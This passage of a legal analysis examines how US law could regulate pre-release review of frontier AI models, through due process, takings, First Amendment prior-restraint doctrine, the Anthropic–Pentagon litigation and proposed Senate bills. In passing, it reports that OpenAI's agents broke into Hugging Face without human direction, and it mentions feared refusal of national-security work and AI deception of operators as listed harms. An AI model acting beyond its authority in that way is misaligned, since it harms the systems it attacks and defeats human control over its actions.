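Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has tested several of these rules. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on contract terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk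 and that no military contractor could do business with it.

Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. The designation took effect immediately, and the company had 30 days to appeal. It did not see the supporting documents until after it sued.

Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes, so Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March. It challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 in the federal trial court in San Francisco, and the one under 41 U.S.C. 4713 in the appeals court in Washington. In both courts, it claimed that the government had punished its speech, denied it due process, exceeded its statutory authority and acted arbitrarily.

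Under section 3252, the Secretary must consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. He does not have to hear from the company. Section 4713 normally gives the company notice and 30 days to respond before the agency excludes it, but the agency may postpone these steps for an urgent national-security interest. Hegseth found such an interest, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

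In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, finding that the government had probably violated due process by giving Anthropic no notice or opportunity to respond, according to the text reprinted in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. On 27 August, she gave final judgment for Anthropic on the due process claim. She held that the government's actions affected a protected liberty interest and created a serious risk of error, and that the government had shown no urgency to justify acting without a prior hearing. The Pentagon also conceded procedural errors under section 3252, which Lin held were not harmless.

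The facts supported her view that the designation was not urgent. Hegseth had allowed the military to keep using Claude for up to six months. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying it told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

The Washington court was more willing to defer, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military procurement during an active conflict. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the judges did consider what counts as urgent enough to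 shorten the statute's procedures a difficult question. By early June, the Pentagon had issued a decision on reconsidering the designation, and the judges later added a second petition from Anthropic to the case.

On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court rejected the due process claim along with the others. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas as finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work. Judge Henderson, who had written *Ralls*, dissented, but her disagreement with the majority was about the meaning of the statute.

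On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported in October that Lin's permanent injunction remained in place. The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

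The two decisions do not directly contradict each other, because Congress provided for urgent action under section 4713 and the Pentagon invoked it. Still, they suggest that Calder could not count on *Ralls* if the Office claimed an emergency. Calder would have one advantage over Anthropic, because an order banning all sales takes far more from a company than one customer's decision to buy elsewhere. Congress could also require the Office to state the facts behind any claim of urgency within a day, and let a judge review that claim immediately, before the rest of the case.

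### Compensation for delay and disclosure

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Calder might claim payment for a 60-day hold, but the claim would probably fail. In Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency (2002), the agency had stopped most building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it prepared a plan. The Supreme Court held that a temporary ban on using property is not automatically a taking, and that judges must weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

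The Court said that a building ban lasting more than a year might deserve special scepticism. Calder could argue that a model loses value much faster than land, so a two-month delay might do as much harm as a building ban of several years. That would strengthen its argument about economic loss, but a short review for a genuine safety reason would still be hard to call a taking.

Calder has a better claim if the Office reveals Calder's trade secrets. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), pesticide companies had to give EPA their research data before they could sell a product. From 1972 the statute promised to protect data that a company had marked as trade secrets, but in 1978 Congress changed it to allow more disclosure and use. The Court held that the government might owe compensation if EPA disclosed data submitted between those changes, or used it to help a competitor. Monsanto had no such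 claim for data it submitted after the 1978 change, because it knew the terms and chose to apply.

The Office might try to attach similar terms to an AI notice, but the Court has since limited that reasoning. Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015) concerned a requirement that farmers hand over part of their raisin crop. The Court said the government may demand something in return for permission to sell a hazardous pesticide, but not for the ordinary right to sell raisins. Calder would compare its model to raisins, and the Office would compare it to a pesticide. Congress could avoid most of these disputes by promising to keep weights and unpublished test methods confidential and by specifying which safety findings the Office may publish.

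## Film censorship, encryption code and the First Amendment

Due process entitles Calder to a hearing once the Office singles out its model, but it does not stop Congress from making every frontier developer wait. The First Amendment might prevent that if releasing a model counts as speech. A ban on release until an official has reviewed the model would then be a prior restraint, a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication. Courts are much less willing to accept prior restraints than laws that punish a speaker afterwards.

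This distrust goes back to English press licensing. Under the Printing Act of 1662, publishers had to submit every work to an official, who could suppress whatever he considered heretical, seditious or offensive. An objection window similarly requires a developer to submit material and wait while an official decides.

### The Baltimore cinema case

By 1962 only four states and a few cities still censored films. Ronald Freedman, who owned a theatre in Baltimore, tested Maryland's law by showing *Revenge at Daybreak* without asking the state's censors. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland* describes it as an unobjectionable French film about the Irish revolution of 1916. Maryland conceded that the censors would have approved the film but convicted him anyway for not submitting it.

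In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Brennan did not forbid states to require submission, but he held that a censorship system needs three safeguards:

- Within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it. Any ban before the court rules must also be as short as possible.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.
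- The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.

Maryland's law had none of these. The censors had no deadline. If they rejected a film, the theatre owner had to sue, persuade a judge that the film deserved protection, and keep it off the screen in the meantime. In the only reported case that showed how long this took, the first ruling came after four months and the final one after six. Brennan thought a censor would care less about free expression than a judge because a censor's job is to censor. Maryland's highest court had overturned the censors in every reported case, which supported his view.

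Brennan set no maximum number of days, but in Teitel Film v. Cusack (1968) the U.S. Supreme Court held that 50 to 57 days was too long for Chicago's censors to take before going to court. A 90-day AI window would be much longer, and even a 45-day one would be uncomfortably close to what the Court rejected.

The Office could reply that testing a model takes longer than watching a film. Brennan allowed for differences between industries and noted that film companies schedule releases well ahead, so a distributor could submit a film early enough for a court to finish before the film opened. Calder could likewise file when training ends and do its own safety testing while it waited. The process would then add little delay, unless the Office insisted on testing the finished product with its final safeguards.

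Officials have more freedom when a permit has nothing to do with what people say. Chicago's park authority required a permit for any event of more than 50 people, and it denied some permits to organizers of rallies for legal marijuana. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the authority did not need Freedman's safeguards. Picnickers and soccer players needed the same permit as protesters, and none of the 13 grounds for refusal concerned a speaker's message. The Court still required standards specific enough to stop officials from favouring speakers they liked, and judicial review that could enforce those standards, and it found that the ordinance had both. The authority had to decide within 28 days and explain any refusal. It could refuse a permit for an event that posed an unreasonable danger to health or safety.

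The Office would like a court to treat it as a park authority, but only part of its process ignores content. The computing threshold applies equally to a model that writes novels and one that designs bridges. Once Calder files, though, the Office judges the model largely by reading its answers. If it objects because the model explains how to grow a pathogen, it is objecting to content, unlike a park official who worries about a crowded lawn.

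### Encryption code and its uses

In the 1990s the government required licences to export strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for the program, a plain-English version of its instructions and, at first, the paper. He sued in 1995, and the Commerce Department later took over the licensing.

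In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held 2–1 that these rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Judge Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer directly, but Fletcher rejected the idea that "one drop" of function could cancel the protection that expression would otherwise have. She then applied *Freedman* and found that the rules failed because the 90-day limit on deciding an application no longer applied once officials referred it to the President, and a refused applicant had no access to a judge. Judge Nelson dissented. He thought the rules regulated a tool, because most people who export encryption code want to encrypt messages, not discuss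 the code.

Calder could cite Fletcher's reasoning, but it has no force as precedent. The Ninth Circuit's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the opinion on 30 September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules before the rehearing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the trial judge ruled against Bernstein in 2003 because he lacked standing to challenge the new rules. Fletcher also left open whether the doctrine applies to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Model weights resemble object code more than source code.

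Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs on his course website, won a more lasting ruling. Commerce let him export a printed book chapter containing code but said he would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that a court should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. The court pointed to intermediate scrutiny, the test for laws that burden speech without targeting its message. Under that test, the government has to show that the harm is real and that the rule directly reduces it. The court sent the case back to the trial judge because the rules had changed, and did not decide whether the licensing scheme was valid.

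In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York looked more closely at what code does. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks the encryption on DVDs, and film studios sued. The judges agreed that even object code can be speech, since experienced programmers can read it. But they upheld an order against posting DeCSS, which they compared to a skeleton key with a slogan on it. Congress may ban such a key because of what it opens, even though the slogan is speech. A program may need only a click to run, without anyone reading the instructions and deciding to follow them, as a cook does with a recipe. Anyone in the world could also copy DeCSS instantly, and Corley had not suggested a narrower order that would prevent this.

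Corley is the best precedent for restricting published weights because weights, like DeCSS, work without anyone understanding them and spread just as fast. It is weaker support for a standstill because Congress had banned tools like DeCSS outright, a judge issued the permanent order after a trial, and nobody had required programmers to submit their code to an official before publishing it.

### Weights, hosted access and outputs

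Developers who publish weights can argue that they are doing what Bernstein did, because other researchers study the weights, modify them and publish the results. The counterargument is that nobody can read hundreds of billions of numbers and learn what the developer meant to express. Researchers do extract ideas from weights with special tools, but biologists also learn from mice, and breeding mice isn't speech. The claim that weights are speech looks weaker than the same claim for source code, and even if weights are speech, Corley lets the government regulate them based on what they do.

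Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so Calder's First Amendment claim for such a model depends mainly on the answers they get. Moody v. NetChoice (2024) gives that claim some support. Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms remove and rank posts. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform expresses itself when it compiles posts according to its own standards, as a newspaper editor does. Calder trains its model to follow written rules about tone, politics and dangerous requests, and could call that a kind of editing. But the Court did not rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Barrett questioned in a concurrence whether a platform's owners make an expressive choice if they let an AI decide which posts to remove.

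Moody also makes it harder to challenge an entire statute. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of activities the laws covered. An AI statute might cover both models that control factory robots and models that discuss politics, so Calder might have a better chance challenging the window only as it applies to its own chatbot.

TikTok v. Garland (2025) helps the Office more. Congress had required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or stop operating it in the United States. The Supreme Court assumed without deciding that this raised a First Amendment issue, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. It reasoned that Congress wanted to keep China from collecting data on 170 million American users, a goal unrelated to what those users said. The Court also deferred to Congress's predictions about national security. But it stressed that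 the ruling was narrow, and the Office could not rely on the same reasoning if it was worried about the content of a model's output.

The leading ruling on chatbot output came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies and Google. Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024, moments after messaging one of Character's chatbots, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025). The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead and, as the free-speech group FIRE quotes her, was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech. She did not rule that it can never be speech. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* notes that she confined the point to that stage of the case and let the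 company assert its users' right to receive speech.

Garcia argued that output is speech only if it reflects a human intention to communicate something. She relied partly on a case, described in the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, in which appeals judges held that a talking cat called Blackie was not a person with free-speech rights. The digital-rights group EFF answered that chatbot output often reflects human expression, including the user's instructions, and that people have a right to receive information even from a speaker with no rights of its own.

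EFF has the stronger argument about outputs. If outputs had no First Amendment protection, the government could order chatbots to give only answers that recognize two genders, an example from Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. But protecting outputs does not make every rule about models unconstitutional, and EFF accepts regulation tailored to a harm.

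Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts Conway's ruling with one by a Georgia state court, which suggested that such output could be expressive. Conway declined to allow an early appeal on the issue, and the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle. Anthropic's free-speech claims against the Pentagon in 2026 concerned the company's own speech, not Claude's answers.

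### A 90-day window under each test

Suppose Congress enacted this:

"A developer may not release a frontier model until 90 days after it files notice with the Office. Within that time, the Office may prohibit the release if it finds the model unsafe. The prohibition lasts until the Office withdraws it. The developer may ask a federal court to review the prohibition."

The court has no deadline. If releasing a model is not speech, the lack of a deadline raises no First Amendment problem. Congress would need only a rational reason for the window, and preventing mass-casualty attacks easily qualifies. Calder would have to rely on due process and the APA.

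If a court treated the window like a park permit, the word "unsafe" would be open to challenge. Chicago could refuse an event that put people's health or safety at unreasonable risk, which in a park mostly means physical danger. The Office might call a model unsafe because it gave unwelcome answers about an election. A court could read the word narrowly to save the statute, or it could strike down the clause for giving officials too much discretion. The lack of a court deadline might be upheld, since Thomas requires effective review but sets no timetable.

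Under intermediate scrutiny, the Office would have to show that the law does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. If its tests take 40 days, it will struggle to justify the other 50 days of the standstill. It would also have to explain why a hosted model, which it could shut off later, must wait as long as published weights. A shorter standstill would have a fair chance of being upheld, especially if the Office had test results from earlier models showing a real danger. The open-ended prohibition probably would not, because it could continue after Calder had fixed the fault.

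The statute fails Freedman badly. The Office can take 90 days, never has to go to court, and can leave Calder waiting indefinitely for a judge. The government has an argument only about who must sue. In FW/PBS v. Dallas (1990), three justices thought that a city licensing sexually oriented businesses did not have to go to court, partly because a business that needs a licence to operate has a strong reason to sue. Calder has more money at stake than most of those businesses. In 2004 the Court also let a Colorado city rely on ordinary court schedules when it licensed adult bookshops, but the city's criteria were simple and unrelated to content. The Office must decide whether a model could help make a weapon, which is not simple and may depend on content.

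A law that targets content must pass strict scrutiny, which means the government needs a compelling interest and must use the least restrictive means of serving it. Corley's distinction between recipes and programs weakens the Office's case here. Attack code can do damage as soon as someone runs it, but advice on growing a pathogen does harm only if someone acts on it, so an objection to a model that gives such advice is an objection to information. A specific objection could still survive. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding test to a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful legal methods, and upheld the ban with considerable deference to the government on the danger. A 90-day wait for every frontier model, including harmless ones, would be much harder to defend as the least restrictive means.

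The government must meet a still higher standard to stop publication on national-security grounds. When the Court refused to block publication of the Pentagon Papers in 1971, Justice Stewart's test was whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A 5% chance of a catastrophe would not meet that standard. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. If a court applied Stewart's test to model releases, it would strike down almost any general standstill.

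Intermediate scrutiny seems the most likely test for a window based on computing power and dangerous capabilities. But because the developer would need permission in advance, a court could easily require Freedman's safeguards too, and Congress should plan for that.

### Changing the clauses that fail

A safer version would read:

"A developer may not release a frontier model until 30 days after it files notice. Within that time, the Office must either clear the model or ask a federal court to prohibit its release. If the Office goes to court, the ban continues for up to 30 more days, and the court must rule within that time. The Office must prove that the model poses a danger defined in this Act. The Office may not object to any opinion that a model expresses."

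The definition could be the one in the earlier draft clauses, which covers weapons and mass-casualty cyberattacks. If Calder filed on 1 March, the Office would have to act by 31 March and the judge by 30 April. Under the first version, Calder would have waited until 30 May even if the Office had found nothing wrong, and indefinitely if the Office objected. The Office would have 30 days before going to court, compared with the 50 to 57 days that Chicago's censors could take. The new total of 60 days also includes the judge's time.

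Thirty days is not long to test a frontier model. To help, Congress could let developers file before they finish their own tests, as Brennan suggested for films, and require them to tell the Office about later changes. It could also apply the standstill only to published weights. That might leave a dangerous hosted model available for a while, but it would delay much less speech.

Congress could let the judge extend the ban once, for a fixed period, if she needs more time and finds that the Office will probably prove its case. The earlier draft clause, which would let the Office stop a release for 180 days by its own order, would need a similar change. If releasing a model is protected speech, then under Freedman an official may hold it back briefly, but only a judge may extend the ban.

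## The 2024 Senate bill with a 90-day review

In December 2024, five senators proposed something close to an objection window. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican about to retire, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, headed by an Under Secretary who could have prohibited the release of a dangerous model after a review of up to 90 days. The sponsors likened this review to the one run by the committee that stopped Ralls, according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

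### A test the developer runs itself

Romney's bill covered a model only if it met three conditions. Its training had to use more than 10^26 operations in total. It had to be a general-purpose model, or one designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. It also had to be "accessible to users in the United States".

The last condition fits poorly with a pre-release review, because nobody outside the company can normally use the model at that stage. Calder could argue that its unreleased model isn't covered yet. A judge would probably reject that reading because it would leave the Office almost nothing to review, but the bill could have avoided the argument by using the words "intended for users".

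The bill defined "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a model outside the developer's custody. This definition would probably have covered Calder's trial with forty business customers, although Calder might argue that a model running on its own servers never leaves its custody.

The Under Secretary would have a year from enactment to design an evaluation, which the sponsors called a "take-home test". Calder would run the test on its own model and send the results to the Office with a written notice. The test could cover only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It would have to measure how much the model increased those risks above the baseline of what a person could do without access to any covered frontier model.

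Developers would probably dislike that baseline because it excludes other models above the computing threshold. Suppose Calder's model gives a novice no more help with a pathogen than three models already on sale. If those three are above the threshold, Calder's model still counts as increasing the risk. Anthropic's defence in June 2026, that other models could find the same software flaws, would have worked only if those other models were below the threshold. The argument for this rule is that each dangerous release would otherwise excuse the next. But banning Calder's model prevents little harm while its three equivalents stay on sale.

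The bill was written mainly to address people misusing a model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no outside attacker was directing them. The Office could perhaps have treated the break-in as a cyber risk, but a baseline that measures what a person could do is a poor test of what a model might do by itself.

### The review and the ban

After receiving the notice, the Under Secretary could choose whether to review the model. If she did, she would compare Calder's results with a standard rubric and decide whether Calder had done enough to prevent dangerous outputs. She could demand more material from Calder, but the bill did not require her staff to do their own testing. She could prohibit deployment if she found that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" national security risks of the five listed kinds.

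The power to "prohibit deployment" is explicit enough for the major questions doctrine, and the list of risks gives a judge something to check. "Insufficiently" is vague by itself, but the rubric was supposed to show how much protection was enough. The bill required the Under Secretary to send the rubric to Congress within a year but did not expressly require her to give it to developers.

The Under Secretary had to give the developer an explanation for every ban, along with any technical feedback she considered appropriate. The bill set no deadline for the explanation and gave Calder no right to see the evidence or answer it before the ban took effect. Calder might have obtained some of these protections under *Ralls*, but it would have had to sue.

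The ban had no end date. Calder could strengthen its safeguards and request a re-review, which the Under Secretary had to conduct and prioritize. Calder could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who could confirm or change the decision "as the Secretary considers appropriate".

If the Under Secretary accepted Calder's notice on 1 March and every official used all the time allowed, the process would run like this:

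| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March | The Under Secretary accepts the notice and the 90 days begin |
| 90 | 29 May | Last day for her to finish the review |
| 95 | 3 June | Last day for her to tell Calder about a ban; Calder appeals the same day |
| 185 | 1 September | Last day for the Secretary to decide the appeal |

A re-review would take slightly longer. If the Under Secretary received the request on 3 June, she would have until 31 August to finish and until 5 September to report the result. An appeal against a second refusal could last until 4 December, nine months after she accepted the first notice.

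### No ban on release during the review

Suppose Calder runs the test, sends its notice on the morning of 1 March and releases the model that afternoon. Section 8(d) requires only the test and the notice. Section 9(a) forbids deploying a model that the Under Secretary has already prohibited, and she has not prohibited this one. If she bans it on 3 June, Calder has to stop selling access, but if it published the weights in March, people will have been copying them for three months.

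The sponsors clearly expected developers to wait, since they described a "90-day window" and headed the subsection "Pre-Deployment review". A judge can use this kind of wording to interpret an ambiguous clause, but no clause in the bill required developers to wait during the review.

Commerce might have been able to fix this by issuing a rule that required developers to file notice at least 95 days before release. Section 8(e) let the Secretary set "timelines for the requirements under this section", which included notice. Calder would argue that a power to set timelines for paperwork doesn't include a power to make a whole industry wait. The government could reasonably answer that Congress had already given the Office the greater power to ban a model indefinitely, but after *Loper Bright* a judge would decide the point independently. The Secretary also had no duty to issue such a rule.

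Even under that rule, the penalty for releasing early would have been a fine of at most $1 million a day. The bill's prison term of up to ten years would have applied only to someone who knowingly deployed a model that the Under Secretary had already banned.

A developer that never filed a notice would have been harder to stop. The Under Secretary could begin a review only after receiving a notice, and could ban a model only after a review. If Calder deployed its model without filing, the Office could fine it and ask the Attorney General to seek "appropriate relief" in court. A judge could order Calder to withdraw the model, but would probably apply the ordinary injunction test from *Starbucks*, which the Office might fail if it could not show that harm was likely. Congress could fix this by banning the deployment of any covered model whose developer had not filed a notice.

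### When the clock starts and what happens if it runs out

The 90-day period for a first review began on "acceptance" of the notice, while the period for a re-review began on "receipt" of the request. The difference suggests that the drafters wanted the Office to check the notice before the first period began, as EPA does with chemicals, but they set no deadline for that check.

Without a standstill, Calder could have released the model however long acceptance took. But if Congress banned release until the review ended and kept the word "acceptance", an official could hold back a model indefinitely by not accepting the notice. Congress would need to fix both provisions together, for example by treating a notice as accepted after ten days unless the Office had told the developer in writing what was missing.

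The bill also did not state what would happen if the Under Secretary made no decision within 90 days. The sponsors promised a "presumption of approval", but no clause contained those words. In practice, a developer could release a model if she did nothing, because the model was legal until she banned it. The bill set no consequence for finishing a review after day 90, so under *Brock* a ban based on a review completed on day 120 would probably have stood.

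Unlike the 90-day limit, the five-day notice was a condition of the ban, because the Under Secretary could prohibit deployment only "if" she notified the developer within five days of completing the review. If she finished on day 60 and told Calder on day 66, Calder would have a strong argument that she had lost the power to ban the model, at least until she carried out another review. It would be odd for her to lose that power by sending the notice one day late but keep it after finishing the review a month late. Congress could have avoided this by making the 90-day limit a condition too.

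### Getting to a judge

The bill did not provide for court review, so Calder would have had to rely on the APA. A ban would almost certainly be final agency action. Calder could have sued on 3 June without first appealing to the Secretary, because the Supreme Court held in Darby v. Cisneros (1993) that a company suing under the APA can skip an optional appeal inside the agency.

Calder could then have requested a re-review or gone straight to court. Courts usually treat an agency's decision as no longer final for a company that has asked the agency to reconsider it, so if Calder requested a re-review, it would probably have to wait for the answer before suing. Going straight to court would avoid that delay, but the judge would have no deadline and would consider only whether the Under Secretary had acted reasonably. If releasing a model counts as speech, an indefinite ban without a prompt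 court decision would also be unconstitutional under *Freedman*.

Someone who thought the Office had let a dangerous model through would have almost no chance in court. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), death row prisoners asked the FDA to act against the unapproved use of drugs for lethal injection, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. The word "may" in the bill's review clause would have made such a challenge even harder. If Congress wanted the Office to examine every frontier model, it would have to write "shall" and pay for the staff; Romney's bill authorized $50 million.

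### Fines and the right to a jury

Under section 9(d), the Under Secretary "shall issue a fine" of up to $1 million a day to anyone who breaks the Act or its regulations. Six months before Romney introduced the bill, the Supreme Court had made it much riskier to write such fines into law.

In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Supreme Court held six to three that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) violated the Seventh Amendment when it tried hedge-fund manager George Jarkesy for fraud before its own administrative judge and fined him and his firm $300,000. The amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law". Historically, courts of law held jury trials and could award money as punishment, while courts of equity sat without a jury and mostly gave orders such as injunctions. A fine meant to punish is the kind of remedy courts of law awarded, and securities fraud closely resembles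 the common-law claim of fraud.

The fine raises the same problem, but the Under Secretary's power to ban a model would not, because an order to stop doing something resembles an injunction. The government's best defence of the fine would be the "public rights" exception, which lets agencies decide some disputes without a jury. In *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), the Court used it to uphold agency fines for breaking workplace safety rules that had no common-law equivalent. Failing to file an AI notice has no obvious equivalent either. But in *Jarkesy* the Court warned against applying the exception too broadly, so a drafter would be unwise to depend on it.

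In June 2026, the Court showed Congress a safer way to write such fines. The FCC had fined four mobile carriers for selling customers' location data, including $57 million for AT&T and about $80 million for T-Mobile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Court upheld the FCC's procedure 8–1 because its fines were not binding. If a carrier refuses to pay, the FCC cannot take the money, and the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the whole case again to a jury, which owes the FCC no deference. Until then, the fine accrues no interest, and the FCC may not hold it against the carrier in other proceedings. The SEC, by contrast, could collect its penalties by garnishing wages or deducting them from tax refunds.

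The carriers argued that they had no real choice, because few companies want to defy their main regulator and wait for a lawsuit that may never come. The Court replied that criminal defendants face harder choices when they decide whether to plead guilty. Justice Thomas agreed that the procedure was constitutional but dissented because he would have returned the money to the carriers, which had paid believing they had to.

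The government could try to fit section 9(d) into that ruling. Another clause let the Attorney General go to court to enforce the Act, so a judge might read the fine as only a demand until the government had won a trial. But Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* points out that the Court relied partly on the carriers' explicit statutory right to a jury before anyone could enforce the penalty. Romney's bill gave developers no such right. Other federal laws let agencies charge interest on debts and deduct them from tax refunds, and the bill did not exclude those powers. As written, the fine looks closer to the SEC's than to the FCC's.

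Congress could copy the FCC's procedure, or let the developer choose at the start between a hearing at the agency and a trial in court. Either option would make fines slower, and under the FCC's procedure the Justice Department would usually decide whether to sue. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could instead give an agency its own authority to bring these cases. The delay matters less for a fine than for a ban, because a large enough fine can still deter a company even if it is imposed three years later. A maximum of $1 million a day is probably too low to deter a frontier developer.

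### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill with a different approach, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, give the department materials that could include their code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy such a system without meeting both requirements. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, which was the maximum in Romney's bill.

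Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would bar a model from consumer use until it met the required safety criteria, but the bill contains no such criteria. The department would give Calder a formal report on the risks it had found. Even if the report was alarming, Calder could release the model the next day, as long as it had participated and given the department what it asked for.

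The department might still be able to delay a release, because the bill does not define participation. An official could say that Calder has not participated until the tests are finished, and the bill sets no deadline for finishing them. The official could also request the training data just before a launch, then ask for something else. Calder would reply that the department only has to "offer" testing and may demand only what is necessary for the programme. A lawsuit over this would be difficult for both sides, since the bill has no appeal process and no standard for when a developer has done enough.

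Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argues that the bill gave the department no formal power to regulate developers but created a regulatory scheme in practice, and predicts that the scheme would grow into active regulation. That seems right, and is more or less what the sponsors intended. The Energy Secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including possible licensing requirements. The programme would also develop options for dealing with superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

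Its list of harms is much broader than Romney's. It includes loss of control over an AI system and attempts by a system to deceive its operators, which the 2024 bill largely left out, but also "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets. A list that broad is acceptable for research but would be a poor standard for banning a model, because almost any successful AI product might displace enough workers to meet it.

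Romney's bill would have required the Office to establish procedures for protecting proprietary information. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill provided for classified testing but did not expressly promise confidentiality to a company that handed over its model weights.

### What happened to the bills

Romney's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee two weeks before that Congress ended and expired there. The American Institute of Physics tracker *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists the bill's introduction as the only action. Romney had called it a starting point for discussion with the incoming Trump administration, so he probably never expected it to pass in that form.

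The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the same committee. A year later, on 15 September 2026, the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote after the Hugging Face attack. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would not act on AI before its recess, which lasted until after the election. By the end of the month, Hawley was promoting a separate plan to make companies liable for damage by recklessly designed AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

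The testing bill does not appear to have received a vote, and it will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A narrower House bill from Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs would have the Energy Department test advanced models only for nuclear risks. It would cover developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, said in November that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

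## The FRONTIER Act and its rivals of 2026

The main House bill of 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), creates no waiting period before a frontier model's release. Section 8 instead gives the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict a model. The 2024 Senate bill's sponsors had expected developers to wait while Commerce reviewed a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* on 23 July as H.R. 9925.

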